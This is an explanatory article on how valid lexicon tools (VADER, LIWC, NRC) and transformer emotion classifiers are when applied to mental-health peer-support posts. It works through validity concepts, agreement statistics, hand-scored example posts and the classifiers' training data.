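# How valid are automated sentiment and emotion tools on mental-health peer-support posts?

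## Peer-support posts and what a valid emotion score would measure

Sentiment analysis automatically scores text by how positive or negative it is. Emotion classification scores it for narrower categories, such as sadness, fear or joy. Psychologists and public-health researchers now use both on peer-support posts, in which members of an online community disclose distress, ask for help, or reply to someone who did. Reddit and the forums of health charities hold millions of these posts, more than any research team could read, and a program can score each one with little effort.

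Most automated scoring uses one of two kinds of program. A word-list tool looks up the words of a text in a fixed dictionary. The main ones are VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary and Sentiment Reasoner), a free program for social media text that gives a score from -1 to +1; LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program that reports the percentage of words in each of its categories; and the NRC lexicon, a crowdsourced list linking English words to eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. A transformer classifier is a neural network that reads words in context and learns from labelled examples to assign a sentiment or emotion. These tools often disagree about the same post. It is hard to judge which one is right without first defining what the score should measure, and studies that use the scores are often vague about this.

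### What the posts are like

Peer-support posts tend to be long and personal. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) compared posts from mental-health subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with posts about politics, sport and cycling. The mental-health posts averaged 1,285 characters and 36 pronouns, compared with 852 characters and 12 pronouns for the others. Only 3% of the mental-health posts contained a link, compared with 26% of the others. Length varies considerably by forum. In Hasan and Saquer's data on suicidal thoughts, the suicidal posts averaged 851 characters and the comparison posts, some of them from other distress forums, averaged 1,053. A thousand-character post can contain panic, a joke and a thank-you, all of which a single score has to summarize.

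Replies have their own vocabulary. Shekhar and Mabaso (2026), in *Alone together online*, grouped the words in comments on r/lonely, a large subreddit about loneliness, into ten clusters. Two were about gratitude, and others contained sympathy, birthday wishes, good luck and offers to talk. Much of this language is hard for a program to score word by word. "Sorry to hear that" uses a word of regret to express kindness, and "happy birthday" in that forum is often addressed to someone whose birthday everyone else forgot.

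Users often express distress by simply stating facts. One popular post in r/lonely read "Today is my birthday. No one remembered. Not a single person", which contains no word for an emotion. Users also joke about what hurts them, as did one who described hugging a plush toy at night while tearing up. Cruel remarks can also lack hostile wording. A commenter recalled disclosing suicidal thoughts and getting offers to buy their PlayStation cheaply from people who assumed the commenter would soon be dead.

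Supportive replies are not uniformly cheerful either. Ferizaj, Lalk and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Yalom’s group therapeutic factors in anonymous mental health discussions on Reddit*, analysed 6,745 comments from mental-health subreddits and found hope, group cohesion and altruism, but also shared suffering and poor ways of coping. They took only the top-rated comment under each post, so replies overall are probably less positive than their sample.

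### What researchers do with the scores

Ni, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Dynamics Among Informal Caregivers in Web-Based Alzheimer Communities*, scored nearly 1.4 million posts from two forums for people caring for relatives with dementia. They used both VADER and LIWC's Tone score, which combines positive and negative emotion words, and rescaled Tone to run from -1 to +1. For each thread, they compared the score of the opening post with the average score of the same person's later comments in that thread. Scores rose sharply between the opening post and the poster's first comment, then continued to rise slowly. They attribute the initial jump to prompt emotional support.

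One of the study's own examples makes that reading doubtful. A caregiver opened a thread overwhelmed with sadness about her husband (VADER -0.85, LIWC -0.88). After three people replied, she thanked them and added that he had early-onset Alzheimer's and that the couple faced immense challenges (VADER 0.54, LIWC -0.48). People often say thank you in their first comment back in a thread, so a jump at that point could come from politeness alone. People also tend to open threads on bad days, and the next day is usually a bit better with or without replies. And the study defined emotional support as a positive shift in the score following replies, so a positive shift would count as support almost by definition.

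A second use of the score is as a sign of illness. In *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026) recruited adults over 50. Participants reported whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, filled in the PHQ-8 (an eight-question scale of depressive symptoms, scored 0 to 24) and gave their Reddit or Bluesky usernames. The team used VADER to score all of the participants' public posts, on any subject, and compared users by Spearman's rho, which measures how well two rankings agree, from -1 through 0 (no relation) to +1.

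On Bluesky, the 154 users with a history of depression had somewhat more negative scores than the 56 without (rho = -0.16). The reported P value is < .001, though a correlation of that size among 210 people would ordinarily give about .02. Among 688 Reddit users, higher PHQ-8 scores went with slightly more negative language (rho = -0.09), but the correlation was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both this team and the caregiver study's team lower-cased the posts and deleted emojis before scoring, which removes cues that VADER has rules for.

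Researchers are also starting to use transformer classifiers for this kind of work. *Differentiating Radiotherapy-Specific Distress From General Cancer Distress* ran both VADER and a transformer trained on GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels, on patients' posts. It then combined some of the classifier's 27 emotions into four negative groups and labelled each post with the highest-scoring group, unless that score was below 0.15. A mainly grateful post could therefore still be labelled as sadness. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) ran a GoEmotions classifier on suicide and mental-health posts and used its output as emotion labels to train a new model, so the new model would also learn the classifier's mistakes.

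### Four things a score might measure

Here is an invented post:

> Happy birthday to me lol. Thanks for the kind words last week, you lot are the best. Laid the table for two again. My brother never rang.

Suppose that its author is a widower, that several people read the post, and that he later answers some questions about it.

| What the score might measure | Answer for this post | How to check it |
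|---|---|---|
| Emotional words used | Positive ("happy", "lol", "thanks", "kind", "best") | Count the words |
| Expressed emotion: what a reader finds in the text | Sadness | Ask several human coders |
| Felt emotion: what the author reports having felt | Anger, mostly at the brother | Ask the author |
| Severity of illness | PHQ-8 of 4, no significant depression | Symptom scale or clinical interview |

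All four answers are correct. A tool that returned "positive" would describe the words correctly but not what readers see, and one that returned "sad" would match the readers' view but not what the man felt. Neither result could support a conclusion about depression, because another man with a PHQ-8 score of 17 might write the same four sentences.

In *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, Mohammad (2020), the creator of the NRC lexicon, advises that researchers may say the use of anger words grew by 20%, but not that anger grew by 20%. A marked rise in anger words probably means more anger, but it doesn't show how much more. He also warns against inferring anything about a single sentence from the emotions associated with its words, and recommends comparisons over large amounts of text. By that standard, the caregiver study's long-run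 trends are a more reasonable use of VADER than its scoring of individual messages. The trends are tiny, though, with a correlation between the score and time spent in the forum of 0.062 over the first week and 0.021 over the first year.

The difference between the reader's view and the author's matters as much. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) distinguish the emotion an author felt, the emotion the author meant to express in the post, and the emotion readers perceive in it. Most labelled datasets rely on readers, who identify the author's emotion only in part, so a classifier trained on their labels learns to predict what readers perceive.

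Distinguishing a post's wording from its writer's feelings helps explain some odd results. *Privacy Discourse and Emotional Dynamics in Mental Health Information Interaction on Reddit* (2025) classes the 885 posts under "depression" as 430 positive, 419 negative and 36 neutral. These figures are hard to believe as a description of how people posting about depression feel, but they may be a fair count of wording, since the posts include expressions of hope and thanks in advance. Similarly, VADER classed 55% of 877,799 comments in r/lonely as positive. Shekhar and Mabaso put this down largely to the language of replies, and their close reading of 80 threads found dismissal and predatory messages that the percentage does not reflect.

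### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

A measure is valid to the extent that it measures what its users think it measures. Psychologists test this in several ways. Convergent validity is the degree to which two measures of the same thing agree. Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure is distinct from measures of other things. A tool has little discriminant validity if its fear score rises and falls with its sadness score because the same words contribute to both. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure tracks an outside standard, such as a symptom scale.

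Convergent validity is the easiest kind to get wrong. The classic treatment, Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), reserves the word validity for agreement between "maximally different methods"; agreement between very similar methods shows only reliability, meaning that the measurement repeats. In one of its examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings must therefore have largely reflected something about the rating method, perhaps whether the other children liked the child.

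VADER, LIWC and the NRC lexicon are close to being one method with three vocabularies, and they can share errors. A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let each of two tools produce a score that is the sum of three independent parts: the author's feeling F, an error W that both tools make because both take words out of context, and noise E peculiar to each tool. The correlation between the tools is then

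(var F + var W) / (var F + var W + var E).

With invented variances of 0.1 for F, 0.6 for W and 0.3 for E, the tools correlate at 0.70, which many readers would accept as good convergent validity. Yet each tool correlates with the feeling at only about 0.32, the square root of 0.1. Ni and colleagues use two word-list tools to reduce measurement bias, but agreement between the two therefore offers limited reassurance. Disagreement is more informative because two scores of opposite sign cannot both be right about the same target, although it doesn't show which one is wrong. In that study, the tools differed even on which forum's opening posts were more positive.

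A common defence of word lists, that their errors cancel out in comparisons, works only if the errors fall evenly, and there is good reason to think they do not. *Peer Support in Online Women's Health Communities* (Zaman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applied VADER and the NRC lexicon to five subreddits on women's health. It argues that any systematic misclassification would affect all topics and periods equally, so comparisons between them remain valid. One of its comparisons is between "Pain & Doctor Visits" and "Weight Check-Ins". If the lexicon links "pain" with fear and sadness, posts on the first topic will score for both because of their subject matter, however calm the writer. The comparison over time has the same problem, because the pandemic shifted discussion towards the pain topic. Mohammad recommends inspecting the most frequent emotion words in the data by hand and deleting the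 unsuitable ones.

Criterion validity depends on choosing a standard that matches what the tool is meant to measure. Labels from human coders are a reasonable standard for expressed emotion but a poor one for felt emotion. The PHQ-8 is a standard for depression severity, but it covers only the two weeks before a person fills it in, and Rutter and colleagues compared it with all the posts they could retrieve. Their weak correlations could come from VADER scoring the posts wrongly, from the difference in timing, or from a weak relationship between how people write and how ill they are.

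### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Most tests of these tools compare their output with human labels and report a few standard statistics. A hypothetical test might use 200 posts from a support forum where nearly every post is negative.

| | Tool: negative | Tool: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders: negative | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| Coders: not negative | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

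Accuracy is the share of posts on which the tool and the coders agree, which here is (172 + 4) / 200, or 88%. This is lower than the 90% a program would reach by calling every post negative.

Precision is the share of a tool's detections that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. For negative posts, precision is 172/188 (91%) and recall is 172/180 (96%). For the other class, they are 4/12 (33%) and 4/20 (20%). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low. F1 is 0.93 for negative posts and 0.25 for the other class. Averaging these equally (macro F1) gives 0.59, while weighting each class by its size (weighted F1) gives 0.87 from the same table.

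Kappa corrects agreement for chance. If the tool assigned its 188 negative labels at random, it would still agree with the coders on 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 85.2% of posts. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it: (0.88 - 0.852) / (1 - 0.852) = 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The tool is only slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds of post apart, and a researcher using it to find hopeful messages would miss four out of five.

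None of these figures can be better than the labels behind them. *Ordinal sentiment classification in cancer support forums* reports a weighted F1 of 0.77 for its best transformer, but notes that the link between psychosocial distress and the sentiment labels still needs explicit evaluation. Hasan and Saquer treat labels as reliable when agreement between human coders reaches a kappa of 0.80. Their coders passed that threshold on every dataset, with values above 0.94 for separating mental-health posts from posts about hobbies, politics and sport. Telling sadness from fear in a birthday post is harder, so coders will probably agree on it less often.

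## How VADER, LIWC and the NRC lexicon score a post

All three tools rely on people's judgements of single words, made outside the context of any post. VADER sums those judgements and adjusts them with a few grammatical rules. LIWC counts the words in each of its categories and divides by the length of the text. The NRC lexicon is only a list, so its users need another program to do the counting. These differences in calculation alone can lead the tools to score the same post differently, even where their word lists agree.

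### Where VADER's word values come from

To build VADER's dictionary, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected more than 9,000 candidates from older word lists, including LIWC's, and added emoticons, slang and abbreviations such as "LOL". Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then rated each candidate from -4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The workers had passed an English reading test and a training session, and were asked for the score that "most other people" would choose. Hutto and Gilbert kept the items with a nonzero average rating and a standard deviation below 2.5, and used the average as the item's value. "Great" has a value of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9, "sucks" -1.5, the emoticon ":(" -2.2 and "horrible" -2.5.

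VADER's published list has 7,517 entries, about 4,200 of them negative, according to sentibank's *VADER*, a page from a library of sentiment dictionaries. The filter for disagreement among raters was fairly loose. If six raters had given a word +2 and four had given it -2, the standard deviation would have been about 2 and the word would have entered the list at +0.4. In the rows shown in *Text Analysis*, a blog's walk through the code, the ten ratings for "adoration" run from 2 to 4 and average 2.9. Those for the emoticon "&-:" run from -3 to +2 and average -0.4, so the raters probably didn't know what it meant. The program uses only the average, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, part of the developers' documentation for the package, so disagreement among the raters has no effect on a score.

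Rating a word without its context works well for "horrible", which is bad nearly everywhere, but less well for words whose tone depends on the situation. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) applied VADER to 480 short texts, some neutral and some written to convey an emotion without naming it. The strongly rated words that VADER found most often were "hand", "block" and "clean". Median scores had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions, including grief (+0.058) and amazement (-0.450). The texts were built to defeat keyword matching, so VADER should do better on ordinary posts. But members of a recovery forum also use some of these words, for example when they write about being clean or about relatives who block their number.

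### The grammar rules

Many researchers run the version of VADER that comes with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, shows exactly what each rule does.

| Cue | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intensifier ("extremely", "really", "so") | Moves the word's value 0.293 further from zero | "extremely good": 1.9 becomes 2.193 |
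| Softener ("slightly", "barely") | Moves it 0.293 towards zero | "slightly good": 1.607 |
| Capitals, if other words are not in capitals | Moves it 0.733 further from zero | "GOOD": 2.633 |
| Negator up to three words earlier ("not", "never", "can't") | Multiplies the value by -0.74 | "not good": -1.406 |
| "But" | Halves all values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5 | "good, but horrible": 0.95 and -3.75 |
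| Exclamation marks | Moves the total 0.292 further from zero for each, up to four | "good!": 2.192 |

In VADER, intensifiers have slightly less effect when they are two or three words away from the sentiment word. VADER also gives a handful of idioms their own scores, such as -2 for "yeah right".

Hutto and Gilbert found VADER's rules by studying 800 tweets that another sentiment program had rated the most positive and most negative of 10,000. They then wrote variants of 30 tweets, for example with and without capitals, and asked 30 workers to rate them. The average differences in rating determined how much the rules for punctuation, capitals and intensifiers change a score. Their table of results has no such measurement for negation or "but", the rules that matter most in a post about wanting to recover and failing to.

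The negation rule multiplies a word's score, so negating a stronger positive word gives a more negative result. Someone who answers "how are you?" with "not great" therefore scores -2.294, almost as negative as "horrible" at -2.5. The rule also checks only the three words before a sentiment word. Hutto and Gilbert estimate that this catches nearly 90% of the negations that reverse a text's meaning, but they were working with tweets. In "I don't think I will ever feel good", "don't" is too far from "good", so the sentence scores as positive.

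VADER's code finds the first "but" in a text and reweights everything on either side of it, which is a problem mainly in long posts. The rule makes sense for "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". In a 250-word post, though, a "but" in the second line increases the weight of almost everything after it by half, including any later thanks and good wishes.

The other feature is a bug in the NLTK version. To find a word's neighbours, the code looks up the word's first occurrence in the text, even when it is scoring a later one. In "I am not good. My sister has been good to me," the code treats both uses of "good" as negated and returns -0.59. Scoring the second "good" correctly would give +0.13. People who write at length about their own troubles repeat words, so this will happen in real data, though nobody seems to have counted how often.

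### Why long posts score near -1 or +1

After applying the rules, VADER adds up the adjusted values to get a raw sum x, and converts it to what it calls the compound score:

compound = x / √(x² + 15)

The formula keeps the score between -1 and +1. According to a comment in the code, the constant 15 approximates the largest sum the developers expected. The score rises steeply near zero and flattens quickly.

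| Raw sum | Compound score | Effect of one more "sucks" (-1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -0.361 |
| -4 | -0.718 | -0.099 |
| -10 | -0.933 | -0.015 |
| -20 | -0.982 | -0.002 |

The raw sum is a total, so it grows with length. If a 50-word post has a raw sum of -4, a post five times as long in the same tone will have a raw sum of about -20. The first scores -0.72 and the second -0.98. Longer positive posts likewise score closer to +1. In long posts, the score mostly indicates whether the positive or negative total is larger. A long post with +30 of positive values and -26 of negative ones scores 0.72, the same as a short cheerful post with +4 and nothing negative.

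Peer-support posts are well into this range. The average mental-health post in Hasan and Saquer's data was as long as nine full 140-character tweets. Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER only on texts shorter than an ordinary mental-health forum post, namely tweets and roughly sentence-long snippets from film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces.

Post length can also make two equally negative groups score differently. Suicidal posts in Hasan and Saquer's data were about a fifth shorter than the comparison posts. If both groups used negative words at the same rate and a typical comparison post had a raw sum of -4, a typical suicidal post would have a raw sum of about -3.2. The suicidal post would then score -0.64 and the comparison post -0.72, so the suicidal writers would look slightly less distressed because they wrote less.

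The simplest remedy is to score each sentence and average the results. This stops the score from growing with length and limits the effect of each "but" to its own sentence. VADER's README, in the copy that Ecosyste.ms hosts, points to a demonstration that breaks long texts into sentences in this way. However, each sentence without a listed word scores zero, which pulls the post's average towards neutral.

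### Cut-offs

Researchers often use the compound score to sort texts into three classes. Hutto and Gilbert call a text positive above 0.05, negative below -0.05 and neutral in between, but vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 and -0.5 as the typical thresholds. Studies of patients and carers have used both. *Experiences of Alzheimer's disease and related dementia family caregivers on Reddit communities* uses 0.05, while *Sentiments of Individuals with Interstitial Cystitis/Bladder Pain Syndrome Toward Pentosan Polysulfate Sodium*, which scored posts on a patient forum about a bladder drug, uses 0.5 and describes that choice as the most common.

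A compound score of 0.05 corresponds to a raw sum of 0.19, and a score of 0.5 to a raw sum of 2.24. A post whose only listed word is "good" scores 0.44, so it is positive under the 0.05 cut-off but neutral under the 0.5 cut-off. Readers can compare the percentage of positive posts across studies only after checking which cut-offs each study used.

In VADER's original test, its scores for about 4,200 tweets correlated at 0.881 with the average rating from 20 people, close to the 0.888 for a single human rater. Using its own cut-offs to sort the tweets into three classes, it had an F1 of 0.96, against 0.84 for individual raters. Papers on health forums still cite these figures. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) cites them but also lists posts that VADER scored misleadingly, such as those with sarcasm, quotations, or bad events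 told in neutral language. Quotation is a particular concern in peer support, because "My ex says I'm a horrible mother" scores the same whether the writer agrees or is furious.

The 0.96 also doesn't seem to carry over to other tweets. Bathina, ten Thij and Bollen (2022), in *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content*, cite a later benchmark on a random sample of tweets where VADER's macro F1 was 0.58 and LIWC's was 0.36. Different tweets and labels probably account for some of the drop, but a researcher using VADER on a support forum still has little reason to expect a score near 0.96.

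### Two kinds of zero

VADER counts words that are not in its dictionary as zero, so a post with no listed words gets a compound score of exactly 0. The widower's last two sentences in the earlier example, "Laid the table for two again. My brother never rang", score 0 for this reason. "Great day with the kids. Work sucks, my head sucks" also counts as neutral, with a compound score of 0.03, because its strong positive and negative words nearly cancel out, leaving a raw sum of 3.1 - 1.5 - 1.5 = 0.1.

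Many posts contain no words that a tool recognizes. In the benchmark that Bathina and colleagues cite, VADER found at least one word from its lexicon in 82% of tweets and LIWC in 62%. For their study of tweets during hurricanes, they changed VADER's code to return "NULL" when nothing matched. Most researchers don't make this change. *Forging Online Community Among People in Recovery From Substance Use* scored 17,922 entries from an app for people in recovery, and the lower quartile of the scores was 0.00. The study describes the zeros as neutral or "nonemotive" entries. Some are, such as arrangements to meet at a park, but a relapse reported in flat, factual words could also score zero.

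Gandy, Ivanitskaya and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that text scored near 0 can still express sentiment. In *Public Health Discussions on Social Media*, they scored YouTube comments about the opioid epidemic after removing every comment that a human coder had judged neutral or unclear. VADER still scored 15% of the remaining comments near 0, although a human had judged all of them positive or negative.

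A VADER compound score of zero can mean that a post contains no words from the lexicon or that its positive and negative words cancel out. Researchers can distinguish the two using the proportions of positive, neutral and negative text that VADER returns with the compound score. A post with no listed words is 100% neutral, while a balanced post has a smaller neutral share. Because Hutto and Gilbert dropped every word with an average rating of zero, a neutral share of 100% nearly always means that no words matched.

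Ordinary writing tends to score slightly above zero on VADER. In *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better*, Fan, Varamesh and colleagues (2018) used VADER to follow Twitter users in the hours around a tweet such as "I feel sad". Among people who reported a negative feeling, the baseline was still between 0.10 and 0.12. The fitted average fell by only about 0.02 just before they reported it, which was visible because the team averaged tweets from tens of thousands of people. A forum average of +0.05 might therefore be lower than usual, even though the cut-offs put it on the edge of positive.

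### LIWC: percentages of words

According to Gandy and colleagues, LIWC-22, the current version, has more than 100 categories, covering emotions, thinking, social life and parts of speech. Experts in linguistics and psychology chose and sorted the words, whereas VADER relied on crowdsourcing. A word can belong to several categories. For example, "celebrate" counts towards both positive emotion and achievement.

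In LIWC, a word is either in a category or not, so the score ignores how strong the word is. Hutto and Gilbert point out that "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" get the same score because each has one positive word. A plain count also doesn't reverse "good" after "not". The version they examined had 406 positive-emotion words, 499 negative-emotion words, and no slang or emoticons. LIWC-22 has added some emoticons.

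LIWC-22 also separates tone from emotion. Its emotion categories cover words for feelings, with subcategories for anxiety, anger and sadness. Its positive and negative tone categories are broader and include words that sound good or bad without naming a feeling. "Negative emotion" and "negative tone" scores from LIWC-22 are therefore based on different sets of words, and scores from older versions use different sets again.

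LIWC's Tone summary score combines both tone categories into a percentile from 1 to 100, which shows how the text's standardized result compares with large collections of other texts. Higher scores are more positive, and users usually read scores below 50 as negative. The average across 15 varied collections was 47.81 (standard deviation 26.39), and Gandy and colleagues used that average as their cutoff.

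Percentages don't push long posts to the ends of the scale as VADER's sums do, but they vary widely for short posts, because one tone word in a five-word reply is already 20% of the text. In the YouTube comments, Tone scores clustered at the two ends of the scale and at 23.23. The clusters at the ends are probably short comments with one or two tone words, all positive or all negative. The cluster at 23.23 is probably the comments with no tone words, since those must all get the same score.

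If that is right, LIWC has a worse version of the zero problem. A post with no matching words would get a VADER score of 0, which looks neutral, but a Tone score of about 23, which looks negative. On a scale from -1 to +1, like the one Ni and colleagues used in their study of Alzheimer's forums, 23 becomes roughly -0.5. Some of the disagreement between the two tools in that study could come from messages in which neither found a matching word.

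### The NRC lexicon and its successors

The NRC lexicon instead records which emotions people associate with each word. It covers 14,182 words, according to *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich, 2018). Mohammad and Peter Turney collected the judgements from crowdworkers. Each word has a yes or no for anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust, and for positive and negative sentiment. Many words have no associations, and others have several. "Abandoned", for instance, is associated with anger, fear, sadness and negative sentiment.

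To score a post, a program looks up every word in the lexicon and keeps a tally for each of the ten labels. Most programs then divide by the number of words, or by the number of emotional associations found. With the second method, a 300-word post with one fear word and no other emotional associations would score 100% fear. The lexicon doesn't specify a method, so a paper that reports only that it "used the NRC lexicon" leaves out how it calculated the scores. The lexicon also has no rules for negation or emphasis. Zaman and colleagues refer to the lexicon as NRCLex, which is the name of a Python package that uses it. Mohammad recommends a different program, Emotion Dynamics, in *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*.

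The eight emotions only partly suit peer support, because they don't include loneliness, shame or hopelessness, and anxiety has to be counted as fear. Mohammad has since published several more lists, and *Sentiment and Emotion Lexicons* collects them on one page. The intensity lexicon replaces yes-or-no labels with a number from 0 to 1, so "furious" can count for more than "irritated". Annotators saw four words at a time and picked the ones most and least associated with the emotion. A word's score is the proportion of times they picked it as most associated minus the proportion of times they picked it as least associated, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People are usually more consistent at this than at rating a single word on a scale.

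Another list scores words on three dimensions instead of named emotions: valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (excited or calm) and dominance (in control or powerless). Anger and fear are both unpleasant and excited, but they differ in dominance. The first version appeared in 2018, and version 2.1, from 2025, has about 55,000 terms. WorryWords, from 2024, rates words for their association with anxiety, which fills one of the gaps above. A more recent list, Words of Warmth, covers social warmth and might suit the replies better than the posts. All of these lists still give a word the same score in every post, so covering more words doesn't help them account for context.

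### One post, scored by hand

Here is an invented post of 18 words:

> Thanks for being here. I want to get better but I can't see the point anymore, please help.

Most readers would see someone who is losing hope and politely asking for help. Five of the post's words are in VADER's dictionary, all with positive scores.

| Word | Value | Side of "but" | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 1.9 | before | 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 |
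| want | 0.3 | before | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| better | 1.9 | before | 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 |
| please | 1.3 | after | 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95 |
| help | 1.7 | after | 1.7 × 1.5 = 2.55 |
| **Raw sum** | | | **6.55** |

The compound score is 6.55 / √(6.55² + 15) = 6.55 / 7.61 = 0.86, and VADER reports a negative share of exactly 0. Even if all the values were half as large, the compound score would still be 0.65.

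"Can't" is on VADER's list of negators, but the three words after it, "see", "the" and "point", have no sentiment values for it to reverse. "Please" and "help" are too far away for it to affect. So "can't see the point", the phrase that expresses the despair, adds nothing to the score.

The "but" rule then increases the error. It gives more weight to the second half of the sentence, as a human reader would, but the only listed words in that half are "please" and "help". The post scores 0.86 with those two words and would score 0.47 without them. Scoring the two sentences separately gives 0.44 and 0.82, an average of 0.63, which is still clearly positive.

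For LIWC, each of the post's 18 words is 5.6% of the text. "I" appears twice, so first-person singular pronouns make up 11.1%. This percentage may be the most informative number that any of the three tools could produce from this post, since Trotzek and colleagues describe a study of student essays in which depressed writers used "I" more often than others. But it doesn't measure emotion, and plenty of untroubled people write about themselves.

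The post's Tone score depends on whether LIWC's commercial dictionary counts words such as "thanks", "better" and "help" as positive in tone. If it counts two of them, positive tone is 11.1% and the Tone score will be high, since no word in the post seems likely to count as negative. If it counts none, the post would get a low Tone score, as other unmatched texts do. A researcher might then take the "negative" result for a correct reading of the despair.

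The NRC count works the same way, without a "but" rule to reweight the words. Each emotion or sentiment that the list associates with "thanks", "want", "better", "please" or "help" adds one to that category's tally, and "can't" changes none of the tallies. The post would score for sadness or fear only if the list linked one of those emotions to an everyday word such as "see" or "point". The intensity or valence lists would replace the tallies with averages of finer-grained scores for the same words.

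## How transformer classifiers label a post

VADER gave no weight to "can't see the point" in the example above. A transformer classifier can take such phrases into account because it converts the whole post into numbers that depend on how the words combine. It then uses those numbers to choose from a fixed list of labels.

### From a post to one vector

Most of these classifiers descend from BERT, a language model from Google researchers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT first splits a text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones, such as many drug names, become several. BERT adds a special marker token at the start, then replaces every token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT). At first, each vector reflects only the token and its position.

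The vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted average of information from all the tokens in the text. The weights depend on how well the tokens' vectors match, and training determines what counts as a match. In "I can't see the point anymore", the vector for "point" therefore takes in information from "can't" and "anymore", and differs from the vector for "point" in "good point".

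After the last layer, the classifier usually keeps only the marker token's vector, which contains information from the whole text. A 250-word post is then represented by 768 numbers.

BERT learns to build these vectors by predicting hidden words. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, and trained the model to recover them from the words on either side. This stage, called pretraining, uses no emotion labels. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that BERT was "significantly undertrained" and produced a better version, which underlies most of the classifiers described below. Devlin and colleagues note that the marker token's vector isn't a meaningful summary of a sentence until BERT has had further training on a particular task, known as fine-tuning.

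### From the vector to probabilities

Fine-tuning adds a final layer with one set of 768 weights per label. The program multiplies the post's vector by each set and sums the products, which gives each label a raw score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose that a classifier with only three labels gives the "can't see the point" post these invented scores:

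| Label | Raw score | e to that power | Softmax probability | Sigmoid probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 1.5 | 4.48 | 4.48 / 6.50 = 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Fear | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 / 6.50 = 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Joy | -1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 / 6.50 = 0.06 | 0.27 |

The classifier outputs sadness. During fine-tuning, it would also receive a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human label. The penalty would be 0.37 if that label were sadness and 2.87 if it were joy. In the second case, training would adjust the weights to make joy more likely for similar posts. Over thousands of examples, these adjustments make the model more likely to choose the labels its human annotators would have chosen.

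Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raw scores of -2.5, -3.5 and -5 would give the same three probabilities. A softmax classifier therefore cannot show that none of its labels fits. Classifiers that allow several labels per text use the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^-score), which converts each label's score to a probability separately. With a cut-off of 0.5, the sigmoid version would label this post as both sadness and fear. If all the scores were very low, it would return no label.

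The 0.69 measures the model's confidence in the label "sadness" compared with the other two, not how sad the post is. A post that says "I'm a bit sad today" could easily get a higher figure than a desperate one, so averaging these probabilities across a forum doesn't give the forum's average intensity of sadness.

### GoEmotions and TweetEval

Many emotion classifiers were trained on *GoEmotions* (Demszky et al., 2020), a set of 58,009 Reddit comments, each 3 to 30 tokens long. The 82 raters were native English speakers from India. Three of them read each comment, without seeing its author or subreddit, and marked any of 27 emotions they thought the writer was expressing, or "neutral". If no two raters agreed on an emotion, two more people rated the comment.

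At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. Both rater agreement and the F1 score of the BERT classifier trained on these labels varied widely by emotion.

| Emotion | Kappa between two raters | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Sadness | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Disappointment | 0.18 | 0.28 |
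| Nervousness | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The classifier did best on emotions with giveaway words, such as "thanks" for gratitude, and worst where readers disagreed and examples were scarce. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports 12,823 training comments labeled only neutral, 85 labeled only nervousness and 39 labeled only grief. On a support forum, the classifier would probably be good at finding thank-you messages and poor at finding bereavement, which is close to the reverse of what a researcher would want.

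The F1 averaged 0.46 over all 28 categories. Grouping the emotions into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral raised it to 0.69. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reached 0.55 on the full list with a newer RoBERTa-based model, and describes agreement between the dataset's raters as rather low. The raters often chose different emotions, which limits how much a better model can raise the score.

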